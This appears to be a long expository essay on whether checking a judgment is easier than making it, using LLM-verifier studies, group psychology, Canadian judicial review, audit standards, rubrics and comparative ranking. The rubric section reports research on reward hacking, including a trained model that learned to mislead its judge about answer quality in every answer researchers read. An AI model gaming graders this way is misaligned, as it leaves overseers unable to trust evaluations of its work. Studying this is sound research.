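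A verifier can also judge a proof without a solution of its own, because one wrong step makes a proof invalid, and a reader can find that step without knowing how to solve the problem. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of them, and only 4 of those were correct throughout. Yet when it judged whether whole solutions were correct, its balanced accuracy was 78 percent. The weaker verifiers, however, marked nearly every step as correct.

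The human graders who established which steps were right needed more than 500 hours for the 200 solutions, including three rounds of review. That is over two and a half hours per solution, even though they had the official answers to consult. Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken at most 15 minutes to write each one. Human time and machine time are not equivalent, but anyone who has to decide whether to trust a machine's proof will have to spend human hours checking it.

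*The Verification Horizon* argues that for coding agents, too, verifying has become harder than generating, partly because any test of a program only approximates what the user wanted. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a test in which AI agents carry out computer tasks. For 98.9 percent of the tasks, at least one attempt had succeeded, so always recognising a successful attempt would have been enough to nearly solve the benchmark.

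Evidence is more limited for questions without a definite answer. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by how well they responded to open-ended instructions, then by how well they judged which of two responses was better. The two rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.97 on two sets of instructions, where 1 would mean the same order. This supports the claim that judging responses takes much the same competence as producing them. But both rankings used GPT-4o's preferences as the standard, and Liu and colleagues discarded more than half of the pairs because GPT-4o's preference changed when they swapped the order of the responses. The discarded pairs are likely to be the close cases, in which weighing matters most.

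Legal exams are more like the memo. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had language models take the qualifying exam for the Polish appeal body that hears disputes over public contracts. Another model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners'. The three models that took the exam scored 70 to 74 points on its multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90 percent. A judge of similar ability may not have known enough law.

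### How people respond to each other's answers

Psychologists have studied when people can recognise a right answer they did not find themselves. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions under which a group member with the right answer can convince the others. They called an answer that meets these conditions demonstrable.

- The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
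- The group has enough information to settle it.
- The members who are wrong understand the system well enough to recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it.
- The member who is right has the ability, the time and the motivation to explain the answer.

On the mathematical problems that Laughlin and Ellis used, a group generally got the answer right if at least one member had it. Laughlin contrasted such problems with what he called judgmental tasks, which involve taste, ethics or policy. On those tasks, groups tend to adopt the view that most members already held.

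The condition about members who are wrong requires them to recognise a correct answer they could not find themselves. A sudoku meets this condition. The memo's weighing already fails the condition about an agreed system, so a council member who has weighed clean air and fairness correctly has no sure way to show her colleagues that she has. If Laughlin is right, the council will probably go with the majority, and the vote will show which weighting is more popular.

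A group may fail to recognise the right answer even when a question has one. *Group deliberation* describes a 1938 experiment by Robert Thorndike in which people answered questions alone and then in groups. When most members of a group had started out with the right answer, the group chose it only 79 percent of the time. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, add that few researchers have directly observed groups at work, so it is unclear how often correct members demonstrate their solutions. In some groups, the others may just have given way to whoever seemed most certain.

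Experiments published in 2016 by Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier looked at individuals instead. People solved short reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that other people had supposedly given for different answers to the same problems. For one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as somebody else's, and told participants that they had originally given a different answer. Some participants noticed. Among those who did not, 56 percent in one experiment and 58 percent in another rejected their own argument from a few minutes before.

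If these participants had evaluated the argument by solving the problem again in the same way, most of them should have reached the same answer and accepted it. Evaluating an argument they thought was somebody else's must therefore have involved something different. Merely defending the answer they believed was theirs would not explain why they rejected their own arguments more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Trouche and colleagues conclude that people are lazy when they produce arguments and more demanding when they evaluate those of others.

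That is good for verification, because a second reader may catch errors the author let through, even if she is no cleverer than the author. It applies less clearly to the memo. The problems in the experiment had logically correct answers, so the participants had a standard to apply once they made the effort. A council member who becomes more demanding about the balance between clean air and fairness might only become more attached to her own view.

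### When the two answers differ

Suppose the council member works through the whole question, decides against the charge, and then sees that the analyst recommends it. One of them is presumably wrong, but she can't tell which from her work so far. GPT-4o had the same kind of disagreement with the author over the two bags of balls, and its response assumed that the author was wrong.

How much she has learned depends on how reliable she and the analyst are. Suppose each gets 80 percent of such yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will both be right on 64 and both be wrong on 4. When they agree, the recommendation is right 94 percent of the time, so reconstructing the answer should raise her confidence in it from 80 percent to 94. They will disagree on the other 32, and the analyst will be right on 16 of those. Disagreement should therefore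 lower her confidence in both the recommendation and her own answer from 80 percent to 50.

Agreement is weaker evidence if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If she also makes 12 of the analyst's 20 mistakes, they will agree on 84 questions and be right on 72 of them, or 86 percent. Lu and colleagues found a comparable effect with similar models. A reader who has the same training and textbooks as the analyst adds less by agreeing than an equally competent outsider would.

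Competent people often disagree even when they have the same evidence. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data about football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds. If two of these teams had been paired at random, and one had checked the other's verdict by doing its own analysis, they would have disagreed about significance 44 percent of the time.

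The teams used different statistical methods and accounted for different factors, such as a player's position. These choices are judgments too, since no rule determines them. The differences in the teams' results were not readily explained by their expertise, their prior beliefs, or the ratings they gave each other's methods. So a reader could not have settled a disagreement between two teams just by siding with the more expert one.

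A larger 2025 study by Elliot Gould and colleagues had a similar outcome in ecology. It involved 174 teams and two datasets. One dataset concerned whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings. Most teams found that they do, but their estimates of the effect ranged from large to almost zero. The other concerned whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the results were statistically significant, some in each direction. Reviewers rated the methods, and their ratings were not strongly related to how far a result lay from the average. An unusual result is not necessarily wrong, so the reviewers may have been better judges than this suggests.

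A mismatch can still show people where to look. If GPT-4o had compared its working with the author's line by line, it would have found that both had Bob choosing from six balls, which rules out an answer of 1/5. Two research teams can find that they treated players' positions differently and argue about which treatment is better. The council member can discover that she and the analyst agree about everything except how much the burden on poorer drivers matters. The comparison settles who is right about the balls, but it only clarifies the council member's disagreement with the analyst. She still has to decide how to weigh that burden, and under premise 3, she can't get that answer from the memo.

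### Seeing the recommendation first

The calculation in which agreement raised confidence to 94 percent assumed that the reader's mistakes were independent of the analyst's. It is hard to keep them independent if she reads the memo first. In a 1987 experiment, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents tour a house and estimate its value. The agents received the same information except for the asking price, which the researchers varied. Agents who saw a higher asking price gave higher valuations, although few listed it among their main considerations. Psychologists call this anchoring. Valuing a house means weighing its good and bad points, so there is reason to expect the same effect in someone who reads a recommendation before doing her own weighing.

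Advice can also push people away from it. Christina Rader, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick reported in 2015 that people who saw typical advice before making an estimate were less likely to end up close to it than people who made their own estimate first and then revised it. Those who saw the advice first were also more inclined to find fault with it and to look for further evidence, which resembles the critical attitude that Trouche and colleagues found. A reader who has seen the recommendation might therefore move towards it or away from it, and either way her answer is not fully independent.

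Knowing what other people think can also affect how a person evaluates evidence. *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation* (2011) studied people choosing among options when each group member held only part of the relevant information. They tended to rate information more highly if it supported the option they already preferred, and those in the majority did so more than those in the minority. Task demonstrability reduced this bias only among people who had not learned what the other members preferred.

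Full independence takes a lot of time. In the invented figures for the memo, the analyst spent 40 hours, and a reader who started from the finished memo needed 27 to do everything the argument requires. If she works as fast as the analyst but reaches her own verdict before opening the memo, she will spend 40 hours on the question and another 2 reading the memo to compare. At 42 hours, checking the memo takes slightly longer than producing it did, which removes the asymmetry between the two.

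The council could get much of the benefit with less work by asking the analyst to provide the evidence but withhold the recommendation. The reader would still need about 27 hours, but she would weigh the evidence without knowing the analyst's conclusion. Her search for omissions would be less independent, because the analyst's list of considerations would still shape what she looked for, and she might overlook the suburban traffic for the same reason the analyst did.

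Judging the essay independently takes the colleague no extra time. She has to spend half an hour reading and weighing it whether or not she knows the teacher's mark, so she may as well find out the mark afterwards.

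## Checking a judgment against fixed standards

The colleague who wants to verify an essay mark has to judge the essay herself. But if the school deducts ten marks from essays over 2,000 words, she can count the words to check whether the teacher applied that rule, without forming an opinion of the essay.

In the strict sense, checking means testing a piece of work against a standard that was fixed before the evaluator saw the work and that the evaluator can apply without first reaching an overall verdict. A word limit meets both conditions. "The essay must deserve its mark" is also fixed in advance, but nobody can apply it without marking the essay. If a reader chooses her standards after reading a memo, her liking for its recommendation may lead her to choose ones the memo meets.

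Few standards can be applied without any judgment. Even deciding whether a paragraph "discusses" poorer drivers takes a little. A practical test is whether people who disagree about the congestion charge would still agree on the result.

### What the council can check

| Part of the memo | What the reader does | Is it checking? |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | Multiplies 50,000 by $6 by 250 | Yes |
| The cited study | Looks for the 15 percent fall | Yes |
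| The cited study | Asks whether the result would apply to this city | No |
| Consistency | Compares the memo's statements with each other | Yes |
| Required topics | Goes through a list that the council wrote in advance | Yes |
| Omissions | Thinks of considerations that nobody listed | No |
| Weights | Decides how much clean air counts against fairness | No |

Consistency is worth checking even when each statement looks fine alone. The analyst calculates revenue from 50,000 vehicles paying each day, but also forecasts that a fifth fewer vehicles will enter the centre within two years. If 50,000 enter now, only 40,000 will be paying by then, and the charge will raise $60 million a year instead of $75 million. Supporters and opponents of the charge could both find this conflict, and the analyst would have to explain which figure to change.

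A list of required topics can catch some omissions. If the council required every transport memo to cover traffic outside the area concerned, a clerk would notice that the analyst had left out the suburbs. But the analyst could satisfy the requirement with one sentence predicting no change there. The list also covers only the topics its writers foresaw.

A reader can also check the weights if the council fixes them first. If it had resolved last year that a dollar taken from a poor household counts as much as two dollars taken from a rich one, a reader could check that the analyst used this ratio. But the council would already have done part of the weighing, for this memo and all later ones.

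### Judges who are told not to decide again

Courts face a similar problem when somebody challenges an official's decision. A judge can review the decision *de novo* (afresh), working through the question herself and replacing the official's answer if hers is different, or she can review it deferentially, letting it stand unless she finds something wrong with it. Canadian lawyers call these correctness review and reasonableness review. *SCC re-rewrites the standard of review* (2019), by the law firm Torys, explains that under a 2008 ruling a reasonable decision was one that fell within a range of acceptable outcomes. Even under this deferential test, a judge who tries to work out the whole range may have to redo most of the official's thinking.

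In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada gave judges different instructions. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who posed as Canadians while working for Russian foreign intelligence. Nearly everyone born in Canada is a citizen, but the law makes an exception for the children of diplomats and of other representatives or employees of a foreign government. The Registrar of Citizenship decided that the exception covered the children of spies and cancelled Vavilov's citizenship certificate. The Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that her decision was unreasonable.

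The Court used the case to explain how reasonableness review should work. Judges should not ask what they would have decided, map the range of possible conclusions, analyse the question afresh or look for the correct solution. The Court quoted an earlier judgment in which reviewing judges had written that "we do not make our own yardstick". Instead, judges should start from the official's written reasons and look for two kinds of fundamental flaw:

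- The reasoning fails on its own terms. For example, the conclusion does not follow from the analysis, or the reasons leave a critical point unexplained.
- The decision is untenable given the law and the facts, including the evidence, the arguments that the parties made and the agency's own past decisions.

Much of the judge's work resembles checking, because the statute and the evidence exist before she opens the file, and she can notice a contradiction without deciding who should be a citizen. But she also has to decide whether a flaw is serious enough to undo the decision. The Court warned judges against hunting for errors line by line, and described the legal and factual constraints as "not a checklist", because their importance varies from case to case. So the judge still has to weigh some things herself, though they mostly concern the official's reasoning rather than the original question.

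Judges, unlike the council, also have help finding omissions. The person who stands to lose has a strong reason to tell the official what matters, so a judge can compare the official's reasons with that person's arguments and see what the official ignored. If suburban residents had written to the analyst about traffic, a council member could have found the gap in the memo the same way.

Reasonableness review does not establish that a decision is right, because two officials can decide similar cases in opposite ways and both decisions can be upheld. The Court accepted such disagreement within a tribunal as a consequence of its members' freedom and independence. In a 2018 case involving Delta Air Lines, the Court set aside a decision for its faulty reasoning, although the outcome may have been reasonable. The Court kept correctness review for constitutional questions and some others that need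 a single final answer, so judges still answer those questions themselves.

One complaint is that judges can decide afresh and call it reasonableness review. The law firm Aird & Berlis, in *Reasonableness prevails but its starting to look like correctness*, concluded from a later immigration case, *Mason v. Canada*, that sometimes only one decision may be reasonable. A judge who finds that only one is reasonable has in effect answered the official's question. The Court came close to this in *Vavilov* itself when it held that the exception could not reasonably cover children whose parents had no diplomatic privileges and immunities, which left the Registrar little to decide about Vavilov.

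A judge might also dislike a result first and find the fatal flaw afterwards. Her written reasons could look the same either way, which makes the complaint hard to prove or disprove. Requiring her to name a flaw still has some value, because other people can then check whether the official's reasons contain it.

The United States has moved towards independent judgment. For forty years, federal courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still consider the agency's view. The majority held that a statute has a single best meaning. If so, a reasonable reading can still be wrong, and a court that checks only whether the reading is reasonable may leave the wrong one in force. The ruling did not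 end deference to agencies on questions of fact.

### How auditors deal with estimates

Receipts support many figures in a company's accounts, but other figures are estimates. A company that sells washing machines, for example, has to state now how much it will spend on warranty repairs. The international auditing standard ISA 540 covers such estimates. It requires auditors to establish whether an estimate is reasonable under the accounting rules, which is less than establishing that it is right.

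The International Federation of Accountants' flowchart *ISA 540 (Revised)* sets out three ways for an auditor to check managers' estimates. She can look at later events, test how the managers made the estimate, or develop her own. The full text, which the Philippine standard-setter, the AASC, adopted as *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*, explains when each approach is suitable and what can go wrong with it.

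Suppose the company sold 100,000 machines. The evidence indicates that 4 to 6 percent of them will break under warranty and that the average repair will cost $80 to $120. These figures are invented.

Looking at later events is often the easiest method, and the closest to having an answer key. If a company sells all its stock of a discontinued product soon after the year ends, the auditor learns what the stock was worth. But she has to sign her report long before a two-year warranty ends, and the repairs in the first few weeks may not be typical. Later events can also mislead her if circumstances have changed since the date of the accounts.

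When she tests how the managers made the estimate, she can check the arithmetic, trace the data to its source, and compare the assumptions with those behind the company's other plans. She must also judge whether each assumption is appropriate, which is harder. Suppose the managers assumed that 4 percent of machines would break and that a repair would cost $80. Each assumption is reasonable alone, and together they give an estimate of $320,000, but using the middle of both ranges would give $500,000. Choosing the favourable end every time may be a sign of bias, and according to the standard, the auditor may see bias only when she looks at many estimates together, or at several years of them.

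An auditor can reconstruct the managers' judgment by developing her own estimate. If the evidence supports a single figure, any difference between that figure and theirs counts as a misstatement. Here the evidence supports only a range, from $320,000 to $720,000, and the managers' figure is just inside it. Under the standard, a reasonable range can be several times as wide as the error that would matter to a reader of the accounts, so an auditor can redo all the work and still be unable to tell a careful estimate from a convenient one. She may also, under the standard, reuse the managers' model with different assumptions, which saves time but repeats any mistake in the model.

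Auditors can combine these approaches, testing one assumption against later events and another against their own estimate. Like the council member, they do not have to search exhaustively for evidence.

The AASC's text describes sensitivity analysis, in which managers vary their assumptions to see how much the estimate changes. The council's analyst could do the same with the weights. Suppose the council agrees that a dollar taken from a poor household should count as much as one to three dollars taken from a rich one. If the charge comes out ahead at every ratio in that range, members can accept this part of the memo without agreeing on a ratio. If it comes out ahead only below two to one, they have to decide whether the ratio should be that low. This replaces some of the weighing with checking, though the council still has to choose the range.

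### Rubrics

A rubric is meant to turn the whole judgment into checks. It is a list of criteria worth different numbers of points, and the grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. Teachers grade essays with rubrics, and AI developers use them to score answers to questions that have no single right answer, for example in medicine.

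The council could write a ten-point rubric for memos about the charge:

| Criterion | Points | Points in another version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates revenue and shows the working | 2 | 2 |
| Cites evidence about air quality | 4 | 2 |
| Discusses the burden on poorer drivers | 2 | 2 |
| Discusses traffic outside the centre | 2 | 4 |

The analyst's memo meets every criterion except the one on traffic outside the centre, so it scores 8. A rival memo covers that traffic but cites no evidence about air, so it scores 6. With the points in the last column, the analyst's memo scores 6 and the rival scores 8. Clerks with no opinion about congestion charges could agree on every mark, but which memo comes first depends on the rubric author's judgment about which criteria to list and how many points to give each.

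The rubric also measures how well a memo covers the question, not whether its answer is right. A memo that contained the same material but advised against the charge would get the same score. The council could add a criterion for reaching the right recommendation, but only if it already knew which recommendation was right.

Moving the judgment can still save a lot of work if many people need to use it. Suppose a teacher spends three hours writing a rubric that saves her the ten minutes she would spend weighing each essay. After 18 essays, she has saved as much time as she spent writing it. The council has only one memo about the charge, so it would gain little unless the same rubric worked for other memos.

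### What the list leaves out

Whoever writes the rubric has to think of everything that belongs on it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied how well language models write much simpler lists. In one experiment, they gave a model 15 English words and a rule, such as "the word must contain a double letter". The model either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit the rule. A perfect answer scored 1, and including wrong words or leaving out right ones lowered the score. The largest model in the Qwen2.5 family scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing, although it could see all the words both times.

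The models had more trouble writing tests for computer programs. Those in the Qwen2.5 family were fairly good at telling whether a program was correct, but only 19 to 42 percent of correct programs passed the sets of tests they wrote. Chen and colleagues examined 164 sets of tests by one model and found that 70 percent ran properly but rejected the official solution, because the model had got the expected results wrong.

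Omissions were also hard to find afterwards. The researchers planted errors in the word lists and asked models to review the lists. Models flagged lists with a wrong extra word 30 percentage points more often than lists without errors. For lists with a missing word, the difference was only 9 points, which could have been chance. As with the suburban traffic, nothing on the page shows what is missing. The same pattern appeared in a system in everyday use, where omissions outnumbered other errors in model-written answer keys by ten to one, though a language model identified those errors.

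These experiments mostly used models that answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap between its judging and listing scores on the word lists shrank from 0.26 to 0.01, presumably because it applied the rule to each word in turn. Reasoning helped less with tests for programs, which have no short rule to apply. It cut the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.27 to 0.10 and did not help GPT-5.1. A rubric for memos is more like a set of tests than a word list, because no short rule generates everything that could matter about a congestion charge.

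So the council faces its original problem with omissions again when it reviews the rubric. A missing criterion lets bad work through, whereas a missing answer in an answer key causes good work to be rejected.

Chen and colleagues partly fixed the problem of overly strict tests by discarding any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. Before this filtering, the sets wrongly rejected between 58 and 92 percent of correct programs. The remaining sets rejected at most 5 percent, but only 5 to 39 percent of sets remained, and they rejected somewhat more correct programs from other families of models. The council could try its rubric on old memos in the same way. Good memos would show whether the rubric was too strict, but the council would need bad memos that ought to fail to find a missing criterion. It would also need to know already which memos were good and which were bad.

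### When the writer aims at the standard

A gap in a rubric matters more when the person or model writing the answer is trying to score well on it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training language models on medical and scientific questions. A language-model grader scored each answer against a rubric, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. Three leading models from different companies then evaluated the results.

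Some of the improvement came from grading errors. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical questions, all three evaluators rejected 39 percent of the newly earned credits early in training and 65 percent by the end. With a stronger grader, they rejected between 15 and 21 percent throughout. The errors were typically credits for answers that met only half of a criterion, or that implied something the criterion required them to state. So applying a rubric sometimes takes judgment.

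The stronger grader did not solve the other problem, which was in the rubrics. After a model was trained with that grader on medical questions, the evaluators preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

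Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. In a sample of their rubrics, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Rubric writers can easily list what an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead. The paper has not shown that this imbalance caused the decline in quality. The verdicts without a rubric also came from language models, which might undervalue long answers. Still, the same evaluators reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, so it must have omitted or underweighted things that otherwise affected their verdicts.

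Researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. A model might learn to exploit a rubric by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, which earns credit for organisation whatever the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step so that the model cannot adapt to a fixed list, but this cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly objects that such methods leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes fixing them before training starts. Other researchers revise the rubric during training by comparing pairs of answers.

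Developers can also have a model judge the answer as a whole. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b's verdicts as their standard of quality. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, then used them as judges while training other models to follow instructions. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, they eventually gave top scores to most of the models they helped train, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same answers fell.

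Training against the judge with rubrics went wrong in much the same way, even though rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b increased judges' agreement with that model. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, they raised the score of a judge without special training from 41.73 to 60.90, and that of a judge trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b from 87.82 to 89.72. Agreement on ordinary answers poorly predicted how well the judge would assess answers that had adapted to it.

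Judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to solve the problem, because gpt-oss-120b scored the models trained with them highly. Reasoning also removed much of the asymmetry in effort between judging an answer and producing one. The judges could write up to 4,096 tokens about an answer of at most 2,048, and Liu and colleagues set aside as many computers to run the judges as to train the model.

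The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these models and found that it had learned to mislead the judge about their quality instead of doing what the user asked. It did this in every answer they read. The same answers fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public test of creative writing, which preferred them to a competitor's about 90 percent of the time. A council that accepted memos based on their scores would also need somebody to read at least a few of them.

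## Ranking two judgments without settling either

If the council has two memos, it can rank them, asking which is better instead of whether either is good enough.

### What the two memos share

Suppose the analyst writes a second version of the memo that adds only a partial refund of the charge for poorer households, which would cost the city $4 million a year. Both versions contain the same forecast for air quality (assuming the rebate hardly changes traffic), cite the same study and leave out the same suburbs. To rank them, a council member only has to decide whether the rebate is worth $4 million a year. She can do this without knowing whether the city should charge anyone, because even if the charge is a bad idea, the rebate may make it less bad.

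Let c be the value of everything the two versions share, and let x and y be the values of what is unique to the first and to the second. The first version has value c + x and the second has value c + y, so the second is better whenever y is greater than x, whatever c is. Most of what the analyst spent ten hours weighing is part of c, and so is the missing traffic.

This works only if each consideration contributes independently of the others. The city's poor bus service is the same under both versions, but it doesn't cancel out, because it determines how many poorer people have to drive and so how much the rebate is worth to them. The reader has to notice which shared facts affect the difference between the versions.

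Ranking also doesn't require a pass mark. A council member can see that one memo is better than another without knowing how good a memo has to be before the council should act on it. Her standard doesn't have to stay the same over time, either. A teacher who gets stricter after lunch will give the afternoon's essays lower marks than the morning's, but if she compares two essays after lunch, her strictness affects both. Demonacos, Ellis and Barber note in *Student Peer Assessment Using Adaptive Comparative Judgment* that this allows strict and lenient markers ("hawks" and "doves") to work in the same team.

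Comparing the memos saves less work when they differ in more ways. Suppose a rival analyst proposes banning the oldest vehicles from the centre instead of charging everyone. This would clean the air by a different amount, raise almost no money, put the burden on different people and send different traffic into the suburbs. If one proposal were at least as good in every respect and better in some, the council member could still rank them without any weights. Otherwise she has to estimate each difference and weigh them against each other.

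In the invented figures, the original memo took her 27 hours, including 5 to read and check it. If she can use the same search and weighing for two very different memos, she will need 5 more hours for the second, or 32 in total. For the two versions that differ only in the rebate, she might need only an extra hour or two after reading the first.

### A model of wins and losses

Judges often disagree about which of two pieces is better, so researchers who work with rankings usually deal in chances. A common model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every piece of work a number for its quality. If piece i has quality a and piece j has quality b, the chance that a judge prefers i is

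e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where e is about 2.718.

| Quality of i | Quality of j | Chance that i wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 11 | 10 | 73% |

Adding 10 to both qualities multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the fraction doesn't change. In this model, whatever two pieces have in common cancels, so no number of comparisons can show whether either piece is good. Two excellent memos would produce the same wins and losses as two dreadful ones if the gap in quality were the same.

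The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If memo A beats memo B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 73 of 100, their qualities are about 2, 1 and 0, and A should beat C in about 88 of 100. Judges can therefore rank a large pile of work without comparing every pair.

### Essays without marks

The psychologist Louis Thurstone similarly argued in 1927 that people could measure things that have no physical scale, such as the seriousness of crimes, by recording how often they judged one to be greater than another.

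Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, recommends comparative judgment for assessing students' work. A teacher reads two essays and picks the better one, and a computer turns many such choices into a scale. In the adaptive version, the computer uses the results so far to choose the pairs likely to be most informative. Pollitt also points out that marking is little more than two centuries old, and that universities introduced it mainly to cope with growing numbers of graduates.

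In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners ranked 564 geography essays by comparing them in pairs. The essays form 158,766 possible pairs, so the judges could compare only a small fraction of them. The reliability of the order was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. Demonacos and colleagues explain reliability as essentially whether a different group of judges, or the same group on another day, would produce the same order.

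A reliable order takes many comparisons, even if each one may be easy. In 2019, San Verhavert and colleagues analysed 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per essay, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. If a school has 100 essays and wants each to appear in 12 comparisons, it needs 600 comparisons, because each involves two essays. At five minutes each, they would take 50 hours, the same as marking every essay once for half an hour. With 30 comparisons per essay, they would take 125 hours. The school might well get a more trustworthy order, but it would not save any work.

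The very high figures for adaptive judging are also doubtful. In 2015, Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate apparent reliability. Suppose judges compare eight equally good essays by tossing a coin, and the computer pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. After three rounds, one essay will have beaten only unbeaten opponents and another will have lost only to essays that had never won. The Bradley-Terry model would place them far apart, as if they really differed in quality. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) studied English essays from exams for 16-year-olds. Judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, which made it possible to estimate how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale.

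Even a truly reliable order can be wrong. If every judge favors long essays, a second group will reproduce the first group's order along with its bias toward length. Ranking also still takes knowledge of the subject. Whitehouse and Pollitt present evidence that judges need to be teaching at the level they are judging, so replacing the geography teachers with general readers would be unwise.

### A model that ranks its own stories

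Language models can do the comparing too, including on their own work. *Rubric Curriculum RL* tested this with short fiction, where no answer key exists. It says a model has a generation-verification gap if the story it picks from several of its own is better, on average, than a single story it writes. This definition concerns only the quality of the result, so a model can have a gap even if picking a story takes more computation than writing one. Comparing every pair among eight stories, for example, takes 28 comparisons.

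The paper proves that, when the model picks from two stories, the gap equals the average difference in quality between them multiplied by how much better than chance the model is at picking the better one. This second factor gives more weight to pairs that differ more. Suppose a model writes stories worth 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, and picks the better one 70 percent of the time when they differ. Two stories differ half the time, by 0.2, so the average difference is 0.1. The model is 0.2 better than chance, so the gap is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, and the chosen story is worth 0.52 on average instead of 0.50. A perfect judge would raise this only to 0.55. Similarly, a council that asks one analyst for two similar memos gains little from choosing between them, however well it chooses.

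In the experiment, two small models from the Qwen3 family each wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then judged the chosen stories against others written for the same prompts. The chosen stories won more than half of these comparisons even when the model had picked from only two candidates, and more often as the number of candidates rose. The larger model gained more from choosing than the smaller one.

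The test used GPT-5.2's verdicts as the measure of true quality, so it shows that a small model can pick out stories that a stronger model prefers. Both models might favor the same clichés.

The researchers got better evidence by using such comparisons for training. A frozen copy of a 4-billion-parameter model compared eight of the model's stories at a time on one criterion, such as plot or character, and the training rewarded each story according to how many of the others it beat. Every 100 steps, the researchers added another criterion and gave it half the weight. Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original, with no fixed order that might favor either. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8 percent of the comparisons. So the small model's rankings were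 informative enough to produce stories that people liked better.

The researchers also replaced the comparisons with absolute scores, keeping the rest of the method the same. On a fiction benchmark, the trained model's win rate over the original fell from 73.9 to 55.7 percent. On health questions, the improvement fell only from 14.6 to 13.4 percent. The researchers suggest that criteria for health answers, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, are easier to verify, so a judge can score them consistently without a second answer for comparison. If this is right, ranking helps most with work that has few fixed standards to check.

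It also helps to ask about one criterion at a time. An overall comparison of two memos reveals little about any single criterion, because a memo's lead on air quality may offset its deficit on fairness. With four equally weighted criteria and closely matched memos, the paper's formula implies that an overall comparison carries about a sixteenth as much information about fairness as a comparison on fairness alone. The council would learn more from four separate rankings than from one overall ranking, but it would then have to decide how to combine them.

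### Comparing professional work

*GDPval*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, used ranking on work more like the memo. Professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts, set tasks from their own work and supplied their own finished documents. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked a model's version against the professional's, with neither labeled.

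Professionals estimated that the tasks took an average of 404 minutes, about 3.7 times the average of 109 minutes that experts spent grading a task for the first time. But the experts were comparing pieces of work rather than verifying that the work was right, and two experts agreed on only 71 percent of comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate how much time an expert would save by having a model try a task first, reviewing the result and redoing the task herself if it wasn't good enough. With GPT-5, whose work won 39 percent of comparisons, she would finish 1.12 times as fast as without help. With the much weaker GPT-4o, she would be slower than without help, because she would spend time reviewing work that she usually had to replace. Easy comparisons therefore help little when most of the candidates are bad. The estimate also uses the time for a comparison as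 the review time, though an expert doing the task would have no professional's version to compare with the model's.

Models have improved quickly on this test. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

### When the winner is not good enough

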